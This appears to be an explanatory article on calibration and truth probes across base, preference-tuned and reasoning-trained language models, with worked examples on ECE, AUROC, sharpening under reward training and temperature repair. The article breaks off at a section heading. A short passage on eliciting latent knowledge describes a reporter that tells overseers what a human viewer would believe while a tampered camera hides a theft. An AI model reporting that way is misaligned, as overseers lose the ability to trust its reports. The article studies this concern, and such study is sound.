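# Truth Probes and Calibration in Base, Preference-Tuned and Reasoning-Trained Language Models

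## Three kinds of model and two ways to ask whether they track truth

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step, the network uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token that might come next, and a program picks one. This procedure includes no explicit check for truth. People still ask these models factual questions, and researchers want to know whether anything in the model tracks whether its answers are correct.

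There are two obvious ways to test whether a language model tracks truth. Researchers can compare the model's confidence with how often its answers are right, or they can check whether a simple classifier can separate true statements from false ones using the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to its output. The results of either test may depend on how the developers trained the model, and most current models have gone through several quite different kinds of training.

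### What each stage of training rewards

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers adjust the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. This training minimizes a loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Pretraining therefore rewards likely text. It produces a base model, which continues a text and does not, strictly speaking, answer anything. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar of 2009.

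Post-training is all training after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the prediction loss but trains the model on prompts paired with example responses and computes the loss only on the responses. The model is still trained to produce likely text, but "likely" now means similar to the example responses.

Preference tuning rewards responses that people approve of. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses, developers fit a second network (the reward model) to predict which one the raters prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Lambert derives what both methods aim at. If π_ref(y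 | x) is the probability that the starting model gave response y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the reward, the ideal tuned model has

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where β sets how close the tuned model must stay to its starting point and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Take two responses that the starting model produced equally often, with rewards one unit apart. Under the standard model of preferences, a gap of one unit means that raters pick the better response about 73% of the time. With β at 0.5, the tuned model produces it about 88% of the time. Truth enters the equation only through the raters, in so far as they recognise it and like it.

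Reasoning training replaces the raters with an automatic check. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model earns a reward only when a program confirms that its answer is correct. Programs can confirm only a fairly narrow range of answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model trained on, follows the Tülu 3 recipe, and its RLVR data consist of two sets of mathematics problems plus instructions whose constraints a rule can verify. Some of these checks concern the form of an answer and have nothing to do with facts.

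As a shortcut, developers can fine-tune a model on reasoning text from a stronger reasoning model, which produces a distilled reasoning model. Like all SFT, this trains the model to predict the text it is given. The check used to train the stronger model affects the distilled model only indirectly, through that text.

In practice, developers combine these stages, so the labels overlap. Tülu 3 was trained with SFT on about a million examples, then preference tuning on about a million pairs, then RLVR on about ten thousand prompts. DeepSeek-R1, which made RLVR famous, went through two rounds of supervised training and two of reinforcement learning. The last round mixed checked answers with preference rewards, so this well-known "reasoning model" is also partly a preference-tuned model. Developers of the leading commercial systems have not released the full details of their training.

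Most careful comparisons therefore have to use open model families, whose makers release a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each training stage. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues did so for Tülu 3. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) covers another such family, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces which of its models were trained from which. The Think line trains first on about 2.3 million reasoning texts from two teacher models, which produces a distilled reasoning model, then on preferences, and then on checked answers (RLVR). The Instruct line answers without visible reasoning, but it differs from an ordinary chat model because its training starts from that same distilled checkpoint and also ends with RLVR. Only the RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without training on examples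 or preferences first.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is computed by sorting the answers into groups of similar confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten groups with equal numbers of answers.

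Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example got 130 of 200 answers right, or 65%, so attaching 0.65 to every answer would have given it an ECE of zero without distinguishing any answer from another. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination, and its standard measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5, which is also what the constant 0.65 scores.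 The original confidences do only slightly better, at about 0.55. Relabeling every 0.9 as 0.7 lowers the ECE from 0.10 to zero but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order. Simple rescaling can therefore repair or ruin calibration, but it can't make uninformative confidences discriminate.

Calibration also belongs to a model and a set of questions together. A model may be calibrated on trivia and badly off on mathematics.

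"Confidence" itself can mean at least three things, and studies that use different ones do not necessarily contradict each other when their results differ.

The simplest method is answer-token probability. Kadavath and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability assigned to "(A)", "(B)" and so on. Without the letters, the probability of a correct answer would be split among "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and every other phrasing. The same method works for a free answer if one feeds the answer back to the model and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False".

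Semantic confidence counts different wordings of the same answer together. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample many answers to the same question, use a second language model to reduce each to a short canonical form, and take the share of the most common one. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all count as Paris. If seven samples out of ten are Paris, two are Rome and one is Berlin, the semantic confidence is 0.7. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove a link between calibration on this measure and the loss that pretraining minimises.

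Stated confidence is what the model writes when a user asks how sure it is, such as "about 80%" or "fairly certain". Post-training shapes this text as it does any other output, and nothing mathematically requires it to match the model's underlying probabilities.

Post-training can change semantic confidence for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt from each Olmo 3 checkpoint and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. Their diversity score compares embeddings of whole responses, so it is only a rough guide to whether the responses agree on the answer. Averaged over 15 tasks, the final Think model kept 38% of the base model's diversity and the Instruct model 34%, against 93% for RL-Zero. When nearly all samples agree, semantic confidence is near 1 almost by definition. This doesn't necessarily make a model overconfident,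 because accuracy can rise at the same time. On grade-school mathematics, a single attempt by the base model was right 56% of the time, and by the Think model 93%.

### How a truth probe works

Whereas confidence concerns a model's outputs, a truth probe examines its internal activations. As the network processes a sentence, each layer holds a list of several thousand numbers for each token, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A probe is a simple classifier on those points. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built theirs for Meta's LLaMA-2 models from little more than averages.

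They gave the model plainly true or false statements, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (labelled true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (labelled false). For the 13-billion-parameter version, they recorded the activations at layer 15, over the full stop. They chose this location by copying activations from a run on a true sentence into a run on a false one and finding where the swap shifted the model's answer towards "TRUE".

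The rest is subtraction and one multiplication. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and take the difference. This difference is the truth direction:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

The probe scores a new statement by subtracting the overall average from its activations and projecting the result onto θ, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A positive score means "true" and a negative one "false". For example, in two dimensions instead of thousands, if true statements average (2, 5) and false ones average (0, 5), then θ is (2, 0) and the overall average is the midpoint, (1, 5). Subtracting the midpoint from a new statement at (1.8, 3) gives (0.8, −2). Its score is 0.8 × 2 + (−2) × 0 = 1.6, so the probe labels it true. The second coordinate does not affect the score because both classes have the same average there.

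In the two larger models, probes that Marks and Tegmark built from comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") also classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. That is hard to explain if the probes had learned only something about numbers. They also built a probe from sentences about cities and their negations, and added its direction, θ, to the activations of false statements in the 70-billion-parameter model. This moved the output 81% of the way to what the model gives for true statements.

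A correctness probe is closely related to a truth probe, but its labels come from checking the model's own answers against an answer key. It predicts from the model's activations whether a particular answer will be correct, which is closer to confidence than to truth in general.

There are two ways to use probes to compare checkpoints. A frozen probe keeps the direction computed on one checkpoint and applies it unchanged to another, while a refitted probe computes a new direction from averages of each checkpoint's own activations. Success with refitted probes means only that true and false statements remain separable in each model, perhaps along quite different directions. If a frozen probe succeeds, the old direction still separates them in the new checkpoint. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used both methods, computing a direction for the base and post-trained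 versions of the same models and also applying directions from one version to the other.

Frozen probes can also fail simply because training shifts all activations by the same amount. Every score then moves up or down together, which puts the cut-off at zero in the wrong place and lowers accuracy. The AUROC does not change, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

### Truth or assertability

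A probe that works on everything one tries may still track assertability rather than truth. A statement is assertable if people would say or accept it, whether or not it is true. "Baghdad is in China" is false, and hardly anyone would accept it, so a direction that represented "people would agree with this" would separate such training statements as well as one that represented truth.

Marks and Tegmark were able to address a slightly different worry, that the probe detects probable text. A negated sentence can be likely but false. For example, "The city of Paris is not in" calls up "France" more readily than any other country. Among their negated statements about Spanish words, truth and the 70-billion-parameter model's own probability for the text correlated at −0.89. Probes they trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such sentences, but their truth probes did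 not have the same problem. However, they acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed". Calibration has this difficulty too. When Kadavath and colleagues ask a model whether an answer is true, they interpret the question as one about accepted truth "according to humans", and in practice people write the answer keys.

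Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made the problem prominent in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, though they credit earlier researchers with similar ideas. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A second component, the reporter, learns to answer questions about the scene from human-labelled examples. One possible reporter, the direct translator, answers from the predictor's information about the diamond. Another, the human simulator, answers as a person watching the video would. The two give identical answers in every case that people can judge correctly, so they have identical loss and the training data cannot favour either. Their answers differ when a thief tampers with the camera in a way no viewer could detect. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) applies the idea to probes by searching for patterns in activations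 that indicate the truth even when the model's output is false.

The stages of training might help distinguish a direction that represents truth from one that represents assertability, because they reward different things. Pretraining rewards predicting what people write, including their misconceptions. Preference tuning rewards answers that raters accept, and raters cannot reward a truth they fail to recognise. Reasoning training rewards answers that pass a check, even if they are unwelcome or odd. If a direction represents assertability, preference tuning should preserve it and make the model rely on it more, and its scores should follow the user's opinion when the user is wrong. Reasoning training would give the model a use for a truth feature, and would reward an assertability feature only where it predicts the right answer. So if a direction's scores follow the facts after both kinds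 of training, including on statements where the audience is wrong, that would be some evidence that it represents truth.

The hope is reasonable, but it rests on some shaky assumptions. All the checkpoints in a family descend from one base model, so a direction may survive simply because later training never disturbed it, and its survival would then not show that it tracks truth. The stages also overlap, as the Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-R1 recipes show. Reasoning training mostly checks answers in mathematics, where a competent person would accept the same answers as the checker. Different rewards put different pressure on a model, but they don't by themselves provide the necessary test cases, in which people would reject a true statement.

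## Why predicting text can produce calibrated answers, and reward training need not

A base model's token probabilities are usually well calibrated because of the loss used to train it. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Suppose "France" comes next in 60% of the contexts that look alike to the model. Counting only whether the next word is "France", the model's average loss is 0.696 if it gives "France" a probability of 0.7, and 0.673 if it gives 0.6, which is the minimum. Statisticians call a loss proper when forecasters get the lowest average loss by giving probabilities that match the actual frequencies.

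Calibrated semantic confidence is much harder to explain. Pretraining data do not contain fifty answers to the same question sorted by meaning, and the loss is not defined in terms of meaning. Yet Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple found in 2025 that the semantic confidence of base models usually matches their accuracy. Their proposed explanation depends on the prediction loss, so it does not apply to training on rewards.

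### Miscalibration as a missed saving

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, had already developed the core idea for ordinary yes-or-no predictors. They adjust a predictor's outputs with a simple, smooth function and measure how much the loss falls. This reduction bounds the calibration error from above and below, so a predictor that no such adjustment can improve must be calibrated.

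Nakkiran and colleagues extend this to language models. For a question x, the model assigns a probability p(z | x) to every possible string z. A collapsing function B sorts the strings into classes by meaning, such as Paris, Rome and Berlin, and the probability of a class k is the sum over its strings:

π(k) = Σ p(z | x), over all strings z with B(z) = k

The model's answer is the class with the largest sum. The probability of that class, v, is the model's semantic confidence, which sampling only estimates. In a calibrated model, a fraction v of the answers given with confidence v are correct.

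A rule can reweight the classes using a function τ that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each confidence level v. For each question, the rule multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by exp(τ(v)), leaves the other strings alone, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Since τ depends only on v, not on which answer is right, the rule amounts to "whenever the confidence is 0.7, make it 0.6". Theorem 7 in the paper states that a model is perfectly calibrated over the classes if and only if no such rule lowers its average prediction loss.

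For example, suppose a model is right on 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7. Setting τ(0.7) to −0.44 multiplies the probability of the top class by 0.64, and rescaling then brings the confidence to 0.6. The average loss on these questions falls by about 0.023, the same reduction as in the "France" example. The rule doesn't change how the model phrases its answers, because the strings within a class keep their relative probabilities.

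The proof starts from the fact that raising τ slightly at confidence v changes the loss at a rate proportional to v minus the accuracy at that confidence. In a calibrated model this difference is zero at every v, and because the loss is a convex function of the log-probabilities, a slope of zero means that the loss is already at its minimum. If the difference is not zero at some v, a small change to τ in the right direction lowers the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, which matters more in practice because no real model is perfectly calibrated. For this loss, it implies that the calibration error is at most √(G/2), where G is the largest reduction in loss available from a slightly wider set of rules. If no rule could reduce the loss by more than 0.005 per question, the error could not exceed 0.05.

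### What is proved and what is conjectured

Theorem 7 does not establish whether any actual model is calibrated. That requires two more steps, and Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only weaker versions of both.

One step in the argument is the assumption that if a model could easily learn a change that lowers its loss, it has already learned it during pretraining. This is fairly plausible because the model may still be far from the best possible predictor, as long as the remaining improvements are hard to learn. In support, Nakkiran and colleagues cite a proof that if a small network can represent a set of adjustments, those adjustments cannot improve the best-fitting network of a slightly larger size. However, real training does not necessarily find the best-fitting network.

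The assumption also depends on how developers train the model. Image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident, even though developers train them with a proper loss too. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this difference from language models to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often continue after the held-out loss starts to rise.

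The assumption also has to hold for each set of questions separately, because overconfidence on trivia could cancel underconfidence on arithmetic across the pretraining text as a whole. This is probably not a serious problem for the question sets they tested, since a model can easily tell trivia from arithmetic and could learn a separate rule for each. But they don't expect calibration on questions unlike the pretraining text as a whole, such as those in TruthfulQA, which are built around common misconceptions. The loss rewards agreement with text, which may not be true.

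The other conjectured step concerns the reweighting rules themselves. It is easy to state "make Paris answers less likely", but a model writes one token at a time and may have to adjust its first token before it has named any city. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the adjustment that each token needs:

new probability ∝ old probability × [1 + (exp(τ(v)) − 1) · g]

Here g is the chance that the answer will be in the top class if the model writes this token next. Suppose again that the model answers Paris with confidence 0.7 and the rule multiplies Paris answers by 0.64. If the response opens with "Rome", g is 0 and the token keeps its weight. If it opens with "Paris", g is 1 and the rule multiplies the token's weight by 0.64. If it opens with "The", as in "The capital of France is", the answer is still undecided, so g is about 0.7 and the rule multiplies the weight by about 0.75. The rule makes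 the rest of the adjustment when the model reaches the name of the city.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this calculation is small given v and g, but not that a model has v and g available or that training would discover the adjustment. Their theory's central condition is therefore that a base model should be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, even if it can't predict the right answer. A model that would say Paris seven times out of ten only has to work out that frequency from the question. This seems easy for the capital of France and hard for a word problem whose answer emerges after six lines of arithmetic.

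### What a reward does instead

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the prediction loss, so the same argument applies, with example responses in place of web text. Reward training is different because expected reward is not a proper loss. It is an average of the possible answers' rewards, weighted by the model's probability of giving each answer, so it is highest when the model puts all its probability on the answer with the largest reward.

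*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a question on which 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. A reward model that reproduces this split gives the first response a slightly higher reward, and a language model trained only to maximise that reward would produce the first response every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists the same result as a theorem called "preference collapse".

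In practice, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that without this penalty, training can collapse onto a few responses that exploit errors in the reward model. The penalty leads to the formula for preference tuning given earlier, which multiplies each old probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales. The penalty limits the sharpening but doesn't preserve calibration.

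For example, suppose a base model cannot tell a large group of questions apart in any useful way. On each question, it gives one answer with probability 0.6, a second with 0.3 and a third with 0.1. The model is perfectly calibrated, so these are also the probabilities that each answer is right. Let each answer's expected reward equal its probability of being right, and let β be 0.1.

| Answer | Old probability | Expected reward | Old probability × exp(reward / 0.1) | New probability |
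|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.6 | 0.6 | 242.06 | 0.975 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6.03 | 0.024 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.001 |

The model's confidence in its favourite answer has risen from 0.60 to about 0.97, but that answer is still right 60% of the time. The model has learned nothing about which questions its favourite gets wrong, and its prediction loss on the correct answers has doubled, from 0.90 to 1.81. A single sampled answer is now right 59% of the time, up from 46% (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), because the model has almost stopped giving its less likely answers. This helps someone who reads one response, but someone who samples fifty and treats their agreement as evidence is much worse off.

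Both preference tuning and reasoning training can sharpen a model's probabilities, shifting them toward its favourite answer. If raters approve of that answer 60% of the time, its expected reward is 0.6. The expected reward is the same if a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the favourite is correct 60% of the time. With such a program, the model can learn the right answer to any question it can distinguish from the others. But if it can't tell a group of questions apart, it has to use the same probabilities for all of them, and sharpened probabilities get a higher average reward.

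Sharpening does not necessarily destroy discrimination. Under the same rule, a favourite answer that starts at 0.4, with rivals at 0.35 and 0.25, rises to 0.60, and one that starts at 0.8, with rivals at 0.15 and 0.05, rises above 0.999. The three confidences (0.60, 0.97 and above 0.999) stay in order, so in principle someone could rescale them back into calibration. This is harder with a finite number of samples. If each question is sampled fifty times, more than a quarter of the questions at 0.97 would produce fifty identical answers and look just like the questions above 0.999. Real rewards are also unlikely to follow the model's own probabilities as neatly as they do here.

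Xiao and colleagues prove that the problem remains even with a perfect reward. The final probabilities combine the starting model's preferences with the raters', so a preference that both share counts twice. If the starting model recommends apples over oranges 70% of the time, 70% of raters agree, and β is 1, the formula gives a model that recommends apples 84% of the time. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied responses, which in theory reproduces the raters' 70% exactly, though the raters may be wrong.

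Developers can also reward calibration directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) combines a reward for correct answers with one designed to make agreement among samples track correctness. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, while a calibration reward improves it. So reward training need not cause miscalibration, but the ordinary objectives give no reason to expect calibration.

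### Testing the theory on short answers

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their account in more than 650 evaluations of base models and instruct models (post-trained for chat). The models came from families including Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama, and had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets with open-ended answers: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o).

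They took up to 10,000 questions from each set and put five example questions with answers before each one. They drew 50 responses per question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Depending on the prompt, the models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, on the mathematics sets only, after written reasoning (chain-of-thought). For mathematics, a script usually extracted the final answers. For trivia and factual questions, a second language model grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" counted together. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of the ECE.

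Nearly all the base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated on all four question sets when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Less accurate models were not visibly worse calibrated than more accurate ones. Earlier work on multiple-choice questions, including that of Kadavath and colleagues, found that calibration improves with size, so semantic confidence seems to behave differently.

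This is the paper's most impressive result, because the theory predicts that base models will be calibrated on short answers, and hundreds of plots could have contradicted it.

Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. This is a weaker test of the theory, which gives no reason to expect calibration after reward training but doesn't rule it out. The size of the errors also varied widely. On the competition mathematics set, the base version of Qwen3-14B had errors of about 0.03 or less for short answers, while its instruct version had errors from about 0.15 to 0.95, depending on the style of response. An error of 0.95 means that the model gives nearly the same answer every time it is asked a given question and is nearly always wrong. That is extreme even for competition problems, and may be partly due to the extraction step misreading responses.

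Instruct models also differ from base models in more than one way. Most have had both supervised fine-tuning and some form of reward training, and Nakkiran and colleagues used a chat format to question instruct models but not base models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) examines whether instruct models are miscalibrated regardless of format or only when they follow the chat format.

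To separate the stages of training, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 with two post-trained versions from the Zephyr project, one trained with SFT only and one with SFT followed by DPO. The base and SFT models were better calibrated, and the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. We would expect this pattern if the change of objective affects calibration and post-training in general does not. But the comparison covers a single lineage, with one recipe for each stage, so it can't show how often the pattern holds. The 2025 abstract attributed the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning", while the later conference version refers to "instruction-tuning procedures". The new phrase describes DPO better, because DPO trains directly on pairs of responses, but it blurs the distinction between SFT and reward training that the Mistral comparison draws.

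### When the model reasons first

Chain-of-thought breaks the theory's central condition because a model that works through a problem step by step usually cannot predict its final answer at the outset, which is also why the reasoning is useful. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected that even base models might lose their calibration when they reason, and this happened on both mathematics sets. The same models were calibrated on those sets when they had to answer immediately, so the subject matter does not explain the loss.

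Surprisingly, base models that reasoned were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of them. For example, if 30 responses give 72 and the other 20 scatter over a dozen wrong numbers, the semantic confidence is 0.6, but the most common answer is right close to 100% of the time across many such questions. One natural explanation is that arithmetic slips lead to many different wrong answers, whereas correct derivations all lead to the same one. The theory does not predict underconfidence, but it does explain why pretraining fails to remove the error. Raising the probability of the most common answer would lower the loss, but the model would have to predict which answer that is before working through the problem.

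Instruct models with chain-of-thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the competition problems, so sharpening apparently did not fully offset the scatter on GSM8K. A model that always gives the same answer to a given question has a calibration error of one minus its accuracy, so the maximum calibration error of an overconfident model falls as its accuracy rises. A strong instruct model can therefore look better calibrated than a weak one merely because it is right more often.

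*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrary result from a later benchmark of 685,000 responses to seven sets of mostly scientific questions. Its long-answer experiment drew ten responses per prompt from instruct and reasoning-trained models and compared four confidence measures. Only agreement among the final answers was well calibrated, even though the responses contained long chains of reasoning. Base models were excluded because they did not handle the long-answer task well enough, so the benchmark does not retest the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in them.

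Differences between the two studies might explain some of the conflict. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, which leaves two possible verdicts and no long tail of wrong answers. On arithmetic they compared final numbers, much as Nakkiran and colleagues did, so the format cannot explain all of the conflict. They report the ECE, but another of their main measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, and a model that is underconfident throughout can still score well on that. Their results suggest that "chain-of-thought breaks calibration" is too strong as a general rule, but they don't refute the theory, which allows calibration to arise for other reasons.

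### Can a model predict its own answers?

Nakkiran and colleagues devised a test of the theory's condition, so that it need not be judged by intuition alone. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. They sampled 50 responses to each GSM8K question from a base model and reduced each response to its final answer. Then they trained the adapter to produce those final answers straight from the question. When the original responses contained reasoning, the adapted model had to guess the answer that reasoning would have reached, without writing it out.

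The adapter is trained to predict the distribution of the model's own answers, including the wrong ones. If the model answers Paris 70% of the time, Rome 20% and Berlin 10%, a perfect adapter assigns those same probabilities. Its average loss would be 0.80, which is the entropy of the distribution and the lowest possible loss. An adapter that assigned 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have a loss of 0.89. The difference of 0.09 measures how far the model is from predicting its own answers perfectly. Computing it doesn't require the correct answers, so one can use it to forecast whether a model will be calibrated on a set of questions.

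The test used questions held out of the adapter's training. It covered Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, in all three styles of response, for 15 cases in total. The models that could predict their own answers were also well calibrated, as the theory requires. The cases with large gaps and large calibration errors were those with chain-of-thought and the one where the smallest model answered in full sentences.

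The correlation is based on only fifteen cases, all from one model family and one question set. Most of it comes from the difference between chain-of-thought and everything else, which the other experiments had already shown. The smallest model's results are more informative, because it failed to predict its own answers in a style where larger models succeeded, and its calibration was poor there too. A test across several model families and subjects would be much more convincing.

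If a base model can estimate the spread of its own answers from the question alone, a correctness probe might be able to read that estimate from the model's activations. In a calibrated model, the share of samples that give the most common answer is also that answer's chance of being right, so the probe could predict correctness quite well from the estimate alone, without any separate representation of truth. After a reward has sharpened the answers, agreement among the samples no longer matches accuracy. The LoRA test does not show that a simple probe could read the estimate, because the adapter changes the network's computation, whereas a probe reads the activations as they are.

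## Confidence before and after preference tuning

Theory gives no reason to expect models to be calibrated after reward training, but it doesn't predict how much calibration they lose in practice. Researchers began to measure this loss in 2022, and their results still conflict on which stage of post-training causes it.

### The early measurements

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic mostly studied base models, in four sizes from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions from several collections, including TruthfulQA and MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. When the options were labelled with letters, the largest models gave them well-calibrated probabilities, even on TruthfulQA. But when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and even the largest model was biased against choosing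 it.

Kadavath and colleagues also ran what they called a quick experiment on an assistant that Anthropic had trained by RLHF, from the same base models, to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities looked very poorly calibrated, but flattening them with a temperature of 2.5 removed most of the error. The same temperature worked on three different sets of questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) published plots showing that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after RLHF. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in Meta's open model Llama 2 70B, where the chat version's probabilities were generally worse calibrated than the base version's.

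Few developers have published such plots since. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results. They describe the review as an illustration that may have missed isolated cases. They ran no new experiments for this position paper and assume that post-training harms calibration. Outsiders have little evidence on whether it does so in the strongest commercial models, so the rest of the argument relies on open models, many of them small, and a few older commercial ones.

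### What a repair by temperature implies

A temperature T changes each probability p as follows, after which all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one:

new p ∝ p^(1/T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. At a temperature of 2.5, probabilities of 0.97 for one option and 0.01 for each of three others become about 0.68 and 0.11. The most likely option stays the same, so the model's accuracy does not change.

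The repair is good evidence that the tuned model's confidence still carried information about which answers were right. If the model had been equally confident in its right and wrong answers, no temperature could have produced a curve on which answers at 0.8 are right 80% of the time and answers at 0.5 half the time. Because one temperature worked for all three sets of questions, someone could fit it on questions with known answers and use it on others.

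Changing the temperature can change which of two questions the model is more confident about when each has four options, but not when each has two. For example, at a temperature of 2.5, a top option with probability 0.50 and three equally likely alternatives falls to 0.34, while a top option with probability 0.49, one close alternative and two very unlikely ones falls only to 0.41, so the ranking of the two questions reverses. Rescaling can therefore shift the AUROC slightly, although it can't change the order of the options within a question.

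A single temperature was not guaranteed to work. In theory, preference tuning multiplies each old probability by exp(reward / β), which amounts to a change of temperature only if rewards rise linearly with the logarithm of the old probabilities. In the earlier worked example, where the favourite answer rose from 0.6 to 0.97, restoring the old ratio between the favourite and the second answer would take a temperature of about 5.3, but only about 3.8 for the favourite and the third. Anthropic's assistant seems to have been closer to a uniformly sharpened base model. Kadavath and colleagues note that in earlier work on gender bias, RLHF models also scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. They warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

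Comparisons of Llama 2 models suggest that tuning can worsen both calibration and discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Tian and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter chat model generally did worse than its base model on measures of both.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed evidence in *Mapping from Meaning*, which compares the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions. They took 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. For each question, they drew twelve answers, measured how much the answers varied in meaning, and tested how well low variation predicted a correct answer. They call the result "calibration", but it is an AUROC, which measures discrimination. The base model scored 0.875 on TriviaQA and 0.778 on Natural Questions, and the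 chat model scored 0.792 and 0.681.

Cox and colleagues then spread the twelve samples over six paraphrases of each question. For example, "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" might become "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" This hardly changed the base model's scores but raised the chat model's to 0.836 on TriviaQA and 0.731 on Natural Questions, closing about half of the gap. Differences between paraphrases also accounted for more of the variation in the chat model's answers. They conclude that post-training may overfit a model to particular wordings, so that the spread of its answers to one wording is a poor guide to its uncertainty about the question.

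At least some of the loss could come from the limited number of samples. Sharpened answers are hard to rank from few samples, as in the earlier example with fifty, and Cox and colleagues sharpened them further by sampling the Llama models at a temperature of 0.6. At that temperature, a chat model that would normally give a one-word answer 97% of the time and a single rival 3% of the time gives the first answer about 99.7% of the time, and all twelve samples agree on about 96% of such questions. Paraphrasing would help here too, because a new wording sometimes tips the model toward another answer. The experiment therefore shows that repeated sampling reveals less about a model's uncertainty after chat tuning, but it leaves open how much of the ranking the tuning destroyed.

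### Which stage does the damage

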